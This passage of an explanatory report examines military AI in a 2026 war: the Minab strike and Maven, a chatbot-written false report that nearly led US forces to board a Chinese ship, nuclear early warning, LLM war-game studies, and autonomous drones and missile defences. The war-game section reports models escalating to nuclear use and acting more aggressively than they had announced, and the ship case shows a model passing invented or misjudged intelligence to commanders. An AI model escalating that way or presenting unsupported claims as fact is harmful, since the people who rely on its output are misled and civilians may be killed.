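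Later reporting makes "humans, not AI" too simple an explanation. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. People had left the false label in the database, and software then carried it into the recommendations. This supports the argument Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) had made in July that AI can amplify existing failures without having created the faulty intelligence. A well-organised screen may also make an old record look more current than a paper file would, though nobody has tested this with Maven's users.

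Palantir's position is a reasonable description of its job. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the records, and a company that builds the display cannot know what an analyst wrote in another system about a wall in Minab. But the people using the display seem to have believed that it checked for such information. The company or the military should have told them plainly that it didn't, and the public accounts do not show whether anyone did.

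American doctrine requires a commander to distinguish military from civilian objects, so this is not a true responsibility gap. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, a shortage of skilled targeters made Maven attractive and left fewer people able to question it.

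Other critics blame the pace of the campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. The speed on the day explains little about a building that had been wrongly labelled for years, but the campaign's scale matters. If CNN's sources are right, preparing so many targets for a fixed date left some records unchecked. As with Lavender, a longer list also contains more mistakes at the same error rate. If one record in 500 describes a site that has since become civilian, 1,000 targets include two such sites and 13,000 include 26.

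Claude's part in the Minab strike is unknown. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the war, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic, but removing it would have taken months. According to The Decoder, Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One cautions that Claude was only one part of a larger system, and Albergotti describes its work as scanning and summarising documents.

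heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. That is plausible, since the false label existed long before Claude did. A language model that summarised the Minab record would probably have repeated "naval facility" in fluent prose. One that also had access to the school's website might have pointed out the conflict. Which of these describes the system in use that day would be worth knowing, and only the Pentagon can supply the answer.

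### The unpublished inquiry

As of 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to O'Connor. An officer from outside Central Command ran the inquiry and submitted the findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained its actions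 in less than a month.

The delay has practical consequences for a military still at war. Staff completed the two basic stages of assessing the Minab strike within a week. The fuller third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually examine all the available evidence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. One of CNN's sources said this stage could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another thought the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president and its director lost his job. Central Command also gave only a few officers access to the interviews with those involved, according to the same reporting, though commanders still ordering strikes could have used them.

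Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He has found that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and he expects AI that copies existing procedures to speed up such errors. Minab fits this pattern, except that somebody had challenged the assumption in 2019, but this never reached the people planning the strike.

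Congress held a hearing on the wider problem in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep decisions under human control as the military uses more AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Bloomberg's account of the investigators' findings, published a few days later, provided a concrete example, in which human approval was required but the people giving it apparently lacked the crucial fact.

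### Changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Planners also use more public information, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets before anyone authorises a strike.

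These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly, but they need testing. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are dangerously out of date, and the new software flags 18 of them along with 10 percent of the sound ones. Analysts would then have to check 116 flags, 98 of them false alarms. Under a deadline, they might start clearing flags as a formality, and CNN's sources described commanders overriding warnings before the war. The two stale records the software missed could be more dangerous than before, because staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch such errors in February now have more reason to expect it. Exercises with planted stale records would show how many analysts find without the software's help.

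Maven also cannot correct the official intelligence databases. After a site is flagged, an analyst has to investigate it, and somebody has to correct the entry in the source database. If the analyst only removes the building from that day's list, the next planner to open the database will still see it listed as a naval facility.

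## Language models in crises and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

At Minab, software passed on a false label that people had left in a database years earlier. In another case from the war with Iran, a language model itself produced the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim appeared in an American intelligence report in the spring of 2026, and US forces prepared to board the ship.

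Such an error would be most dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers. Several governments have promised that people will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but they have promised much less about who or what writes the reports those people read.

### The report on the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the answer in the usual format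 for intelligence reports, and sent it to others in the military.

Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. CNN reported that officials "dug deeper" only just before the planned operation and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo (reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits the analyst with the discovery. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

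Nobody has said publicly what made the officials look again. If it was a routine check before every boarding, it would probably catch the next false report too, but if one person happened to find the claim odd, the next report might get through. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. The other outlets rely on CNN, so their reports add no evidence beyond that of the four sources.

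One of those sources said the report "almost started a war". A forced boarding would have angered China, but war was far from certain. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. The affair embarrassed the US government and infuriated China but led to no fighting, although the Americans had not boarded by force and were not at war with Iran at the time. It also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

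The Maritime Executive calls the 2026 error a hallucination, meaning that the language model stated something invented as fact, but the model may instead have misjudged real cargo. Goods such as vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium tubes have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a chatbot that found them on a manifest could have concluded that they were for nuclear use. Anyone who opened the manifest could see that an invented item wasn't listed, but only someone who knew the trade could see that a listed item had been misjudged.

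Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who passed on the chatbot's answer without noticing that it was wrong. It fits the commanders less well, because there is no sign they knew the conclusion came from a machine. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, as the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes did when he accepted reports of a descending aircraft. The document's standard format probably added to their trust, since readers would normally assume an analyst had weighed the sources behind it.

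Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The false report on the ship came from inside Special Operations Command. Its head, Admiral Frank Bradley, is among the senior officers in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). In August he credited AI with making previously impossible missions feasible, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations,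 raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship incident and Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter as saying that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No intelligence service can guarantee that, but it could require every report to mark the claims that came from a language model and link each one to its source document. An auditor could then check whether analysts had complied, and a commander would know which claims to question first.

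### What Petrov had to go on

Keating contrasts the ship case with the case of Stanislav Petrov, whom many people have in mind when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computer reported an American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, which the system registered as rocket flames.

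Petrov later said in interviews that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar also showed no missiles. He still wasn't certain that the alarm was false, and decades later he put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

The lack of radar detections became stronger evidence of a false alarm as the minutes passed, because the radars could only detect missiles that had risen above their horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that on a given night the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If the radars would by now have detected 95 percent of real attacks but have detected nothing, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. This check works only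 because radar and satellites detect missiles in different ways, so sunlight on clouds will not cause a false alarm in both.

An intelligence report written by a language model offers fewer clues of this kind. A reader can still ask whether its story makes sense, as Petrov did with his computer's warning. For instance, it would be strange for a government to ship parts for nuclear weapons through a war zone on a commercial vessel and declare them on the manifest. Perhaps an official thought of this in the spring of 2026. But a language model can usually supply a plausible explanation for an odd fact, whereas Petrov's computer could only report five missiles.

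Petrov also knew that a machine had raised the alarm and knew that machine's history. The commanders reading about the ship apparently knew neither of these things. For confirmation, they needed someone to check the manifest itself or find a source the chatbot had not used. Asking the chatbot again would have added little, because a model that misreads a document once is quite likely to misread it the same way again.

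Language models tend to write right and wrong answers with equal fluency, so the prose is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. A model can be prompted to give a confidence rating, but the rating helps only if someone has tested whether it matches the model's accuracy. In 1983, for example, the Soviet satellite warning system gave a false alarm of a missile attack its highest reliability rating.

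Petrov's story is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests. He is famous because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would be blamed for it. Petrov also had no authority to launch weapons. If he had reported an attack, officers above him and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide what to do, in less time and with worse information.

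### Language models in war games

Analysts can use chatbots to get facts, but staff could also ask a chatbot what to do in a crisis. Researchers have tested how language models make such decisions by putting them in charge of imaginary countries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. No government would sensibly deploy such a model as an adviser, so its results are better evidence of what that training suppresses than of how a deployed adviser would behave.

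Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people the same year in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed on individual actions, and small changes in the instructions affected how aggressive the models were. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as sociopaths made little difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for a group of people who disagree. These findings are more mixed than the summary Payne (2026) gives in *AI Arms and Influence*, that the models were significantly more aggressive than people.

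The models in both studies are several generations old. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower in a crisis with another superpower. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from thirty options that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

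The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level at least once. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic strikes target the enemy's homeland. The counts in brackets are calculated from Payne's percentages and the 14 sides each model played, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
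|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts, or worse | 100% (14) | 100% (14) | 93% (13) |
| Tactical nuclear use or worse | 86% (12) | 79% (11) | 64% (9) |
| Threat of strategic strikes or worse | 64% (9) | 29% (4) | 36% (5) |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% (1) | 14% (2) |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. Payne describes these wars as GPT-5.2's own choice in some footnotes, but not in his main results. The other rows may also include some accidents, because 86 percent of the games had at least one.

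Eight of the thirty options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 45 choices, or 6.9 percent. Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. The other side de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which helped the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev back down. An adviser that never recommended such a trade would have been a bad one. The models in Payne's games chose their own moves, so the games don't show that a model would leave concessions out if a president asked it for a list of options.

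For anyone buying such a system, the most useful result is that deadlines changed how the models behaved. In nine games with no stated deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time it faced another model, and it used tactical nuclear weapons while playing only one of its six sides. In the twelve games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games against the other models. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, describing it as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Claude won every open-ended game against other models but only a third of those with deadlines.

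Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. Still, if the test had included only open-ended games, GPT-5.2 would have looked far safer than it was in the games with deadlines. Armed forces that test models for crisis work should run the same scenario with and without a time limit, which would also separate the two effects.

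### Why the games are poor forecasts

Payne's percentages do not estimate how often an AI would start a nuclear war. The game required a winner, and every match produced one, so a model that accepted an inconclusive peace might lose. The scenarios also encouraged bold action. In one, Claude noted that it had been "explicitly" told that the opportunity might not come again and that it had to press its advantage. A model that attacks after reading such instructions may be following them rather than showing a preference for war.

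Payne's game had no human players, so it cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. He calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and they are, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders risk losing cities, and people playing a war game might also launch nuclear weapons when they would never do so in reality. Payne himself argues that such simulations need calibrating against known patterns of human reasoning.

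The sample is also so small that one more accident could have raised GPT-5.2's rate of all-out war from 14 to 21 percent. Each model played alone, with no foreign minister or general to object. Newer models may behave differently.

Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than announced in 70 percent of its mid-level actions. It made those announcements to an enemy in a game that allowed bluffing, and human strategists bluff too. The games did not test whether models would deceive the officers they work for, so the false announcements don't show that they would.

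The experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. They show that a model can look cautious in one setting and reckless in another, and that it can describe a nuclear campaign in reassuring words. An officer who reads only that description might not grasp what the model is recommending.

### What governments have promised

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such statement with the United States. The main American and allied commitments are worded differently, which affects how much they cover.

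| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy that a later administration can replace |
| Statement by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
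| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise without inspection |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision, which must require positive human action | Statement of policy in law, with no penalty attached |

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not join either joint statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia were among the countries that voted against it. An American bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it in that session and instead adopted the milder wording of the defence act.

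American policy has since loosened in at least one respect. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25, and an accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, as the three senators complained in their letter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes a new memorandum of 5 June 2026 that tells agencies to adopt AI faster and lifts some of Biden's restrictions. It is unclear whether the nuclear prohibition survives in another form, but the provision in the defence act remains law.

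Even if every government kept its word, AI could still shape most of what a president knows when deciding whether to launch. Software could classify a flash seen by a satellite, compare it with radar data and estimate where the missiles are heading. A language model could summarise intercepted messages about the enemy's intentions, and planning software could draft the options for a response. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI should give leaders better information faster but must never make the decisions for them. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearby could take much less, so the president might have only a few minutes to question a summary.

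Some of these uses could make a mistaken launch less likely. A program trained to recognise sunlight on clouds might have prevented the alarm of 1983, and faster processing could leave more time to think. A blanket ban on AI in early warning would give up those benefits. The danger is greater when software merges several sources into one conclusion, because the president's advisers may not notice that the satellite and radar data conflict.

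An error like the one in the ship case would not break the Biden–Xi formula if it happened in a nuclear crisis, because a person would still make the final decision. The broader American formula covers "informing" that decision, but even this might not help, because a person did take part in informing the commanders about the ship. An analyst queried the chatbot and sent out the result. A more useful promise would commit governments to show decision-makers the separate sensor readings and to mark any assessment that a model wrote. Other states could not easily verify such a promise, but each government would have its own reasons to keep it.

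### The case for an automated response

In 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed considering an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance. They argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could shorten the warning of an attack so much that no president could detect it, decide on a response and get the order out before the weapons landed. An enemy that believed this might be tempted to strike first and kill the leadership.

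The name comes from a Soviet system called Perimeter, which entered service in the 1980s. According to the usual accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the system had lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker, so people still took the last step. A system designed to respond before the missiles landed would have to act on warning data instead of waiting for explosions. Such data produced a false alarm in 1983.

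Automation could in theory strengthen deterrence. An enemy may doubt that a president would order the deaths of millions after an attack, but an automated system would retaliate without such an order. Payne cites Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. This is the best evidence for the proposal, though it comes from survey experiments. Deterrence would also require the enemy to know about the system and believe that nobody could switch it off.

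Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He was one of the military's strongest advocates of AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. Critics pointed to the record of false alarms, which includes American as well as Soviet ones. In 1979 a training scenario made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Officers compared the displays with data from the sensors and found no attack. Engineers would also have no real nuclear attacks to train the software on, so they would have to rely on simulations.

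The United States also has less need to hurry than the proposal implies. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them, and they could retaliate hours or days after an attack. Speed matters mainly because an attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos or kill everyone with the authority to order a launch. Better communications and a protected line of succession would address the second danger without handing the decision to software. A president can also delegate to people in advance, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s when he authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. This risks an unauthorised launch, but a commander can at least wait for data from a second sensor when the first report looks wrong.

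## Drones and missile defences that act without waiting for a person

A missile skimming the waves stays below the horizon until it is close, so a warship's crew often has no time to wait for a second sensor. Since about 1980, navies have let guns fire at such missiles without anyone's approval, and few people object. In Ukraine, both armies have a different reason to delegate. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that needs a person's help in the last kilometre often misses.

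### A missile at 25 kilometres

A radar 16 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 29 seconds if it flies at 850 metres a second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to destroy the faster missile 10 kilometres from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 600 metres a second. The interceptor takes about 17 seconds to get there, and the missile covers 14 kilometres in those 17 seconds. The ship therefore has to launch when the missile is 24 kilometres away, one second after it appears.

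| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Time to decide, for an interception 10 km out | 33 seconds | 1 second |
| Time to decide, for an interception 5 km out | 58 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time the missile spends within 1.5 km, roughly the reach of a close-in gun | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

A person can approve a shot at the slower missile. Against the faster one, a crew that needs ten seconds to approve a shot misses the chance to fire at the longer range but can still fire at 5 kilometres. If four fast missiles appear together, the crew has under four seconds for each, and a person who must approve every shot will probably let one through.

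The American Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, is the last defence on many ships. In automatic mode it searches for objects, calculates from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, and fires up to 75 rounds a second, tracking its own bullets to correct its aim. The crew can switch it off, so a person is nominally on the loop, but nobody can usefully step in during a two-second engagement. The crew's main decision is when to turn the automatic mode on. In 1987 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was still on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. A lookout had spotted the missiles only moments before.

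### Why few people object

A warship at sea normally has little around it, and almost nothing civilian flies straight at it low and very fast. The target is an unmanned missile, so a correct shot kills no one. The crew can also limit automatic mode to the minutes or hours when they expect an attack, which leaves little time for the surroundings to change after the crew has judged them safe.

The gun's accidents happened when its surroundings were not empty. In 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. The Patriot batteries in 2003 had the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of friendly flights in the sky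 they were defending.

The US Army later moved the gun to bases in Iraq, where missed shells could fall on houses, so it used ammunition that bursts in the air. People accept this delegation under particular conditions, which an armed force has to establish again when it moves the weapon.

Drones that intercept other drones meet at least one of these conditions, since their targets are also unmanned, while drones that attack vehicles or soldiers meet fewer. Dozens of Ukrainian companies are working on automatic guidance for interceptor drones, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*.

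### How a drone finishes an attack without its operator

A jammer transmits on a drone's radio frequencies so that the drone can no longer pick out its operator's signal. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit also sends drones false commands that appear to come from their operators, a technique called spoofing. Depending on its programming, a jammed drone may fly on or return to the last place where it had a stable signal. The officer's unit switches its jammer on and off to keep returning drones flying back and forth until they run out of fuel.

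A small attack drone is most likely to lose its link to the operator near the end of its flight, when it flies low behind hills or buildings and comes within range of the jammers that protect the target. Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. The operator finds a target in the drone's camera picture and marks it. The software stores the pattern of pixels inside the mark and looks for the closest match in the next frame. If the match has moved left of centre, the drone steers left. The software repeats this many times a second until impact, updating the stored pattern as the target's image grows and changes shape.

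That updating is also a weakness, because the pattern can gradually include more of the background. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. The swerve may have happened for this reason.

Some long-range drones also use cameras to find their way. Ukraine's defence ministry, cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), says that its drones compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images when jamming makes satellite navigation useless. American Tomahawk missiles did something similar in the 1980s. This kind of software can locate the drone without choosing what to hit.

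The best-known hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. It reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target could often manage with one or two. These drone counts fit the percentages fairly well, since a 15 percent hit rate means about seven drones per hit and a 75 percent rate means 1.3.

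These figures describe the situation around the end of 2024, manufacturers had an interest in them, and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius". The hit rate for manually flown drones is also uncertain. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that it had fallen to 30–50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rise from 40 to 75 percent would nearly double the hit rate, whereas CSIS's figures imply three or four times as many hits. Pilots also disagree about how well the guidance works. One pilot, quoted by Reuters and cited in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and said there was "absolutely no way" he could have reached it without the guidance. Another told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "raw, unfinished" and coped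 badly with a vehicle driving over rough ground.

The operator delegates very little here. A person has looked at the target and chosen it, and a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour hits 40 seconds after locking on from 1 kilometre away. Once the link is lost, the operator can't call off the attack, just as an artillery crew can't recall a shell in flight. But this means nobody can stop the drone if a child walks up to the vehicle. That period gets longer as the software's range increases. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that CSIS describes, can work autonomously from up to 3 kilometres away, a distance that takes two minutes to cover at the same speed.

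### Drones that look for their own targets

A searching drone is given an area and a list of target types. Its software detects and classifies objects in the camera picture and picks one to attack without any person having seen it, which makes the drone a fully autonomous weapon. Moving from terminal guidance to search requires more computing power, but not much more money. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), a Ukrainian research group and a technology news site, found that a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, is enough for visual navigation. Computers of similar power can already steer a drone to a target that an operator has chosen. Finding and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which is also on general sale.

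| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack on a target the operator chose | In wide use on small drones since 2025 and on medium-range ones since 2026 | In use, with faults reported in Lancet drones in 2023 and 2024 |
| Searches for its own target | In development, with no large-scale use as of September 2026 | In use on the V2U, a newer version of the Molniya and, by December 2026, some jet-powered drones |

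The dates for Ukrainian terminal guidance come from Trench Art, a military newsletter. The comparison of drones that search for targets relies largely on Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet with good reason to publicise the claim, reported his view that Russia was ahead, but he makes similar claims about Russian drones in the Ukrainian press.

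On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap drone resembling a model aeroplane, killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that these were believed to be the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Investigators found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), they judged such drones autonomous partly because the drones had no antennas for an operator.

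Reports differ on how much the software decided. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone "determined targets on its own". The Insider (2026), in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, reports that operators sent it towards a particular gas station and the AI chose the target only in the final stretch. Kramer (2026), reporting for the New York Times, writes that the drone hit a wall as it tried to navigate towards the gas station. The three victims may therefore have died because of a steering error rather than a choice of target. In either case, a person had picked a civilian site to attack, and nobody could stop the drone once it was in the air.

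A larger attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 included 29 jet-powered drones, which killed nine people and damaged apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. Beskrestnov, in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), said that separate sets of jammers now block satellite navigation and radio control over the city, so Russia's Shahed-type long-range drones fell back on their own guidance and struck essentially "anywhere". Beskrestnov has an interest in showing that the jamming works, and scattered hits on a city could also be deliberate. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites an analyst who thinks Russia flew by day to test and calibrate its drones' camera guidance, using footage that residents post online to see what they hit.

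If Beskrestnov is right, the defenders' jamming removed the human operator from the attack, and software chose where some of the drones came down. The jamming may still have saved lives, because a drone with a working link can hit the target its pilot chooses.

### Decoys, camouflage and armed men

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. In its summary, CSIS credits AI with seeing through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but in its chapter on the subject it lists them among the main obstacles for both algorithms and people. These claims can both be true, because software trained on thousands of pictures of last month's decoys may spot them better than a tired pilot until the enemy changes the decoys. CSIS adds that the models need constant new data from the front to stay accurate.

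With terminal guidance, a decoy has to fool the person who marks the target. That person may have other evidence, such as a thermal camera showing that the "tank" has no warm engine. A drone that searches for its own targets has only its sensors and training. An attacker who strikes a decoy usually loses one cheap drone, so an army can tolerate many such errors.

Software can also mistake civilians for soldiers, and an enemy's camouflage can make this error more common. The ZIR software distinguishes infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans, but soldiers on both sides drive civilian vans. Leaving vans off the target list gives enemy troops a safe way to travel, while including them endangers civilians who drive vans near the front. Beskrestnov said that Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon, but police officers also carry weapons, and a soldier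 who is surrendering may still have a rifle slung over his shoulder.

### Faster plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested whether machines can speed up planning as well as firing. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in April 2025, software proposes which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets. Battle managers, the officers who normally make these choices, do the same task without the software.

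The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second experiment the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone. Its accuracy was about the same. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that the software was about 400 times faster, though not all of its plans would have worked.

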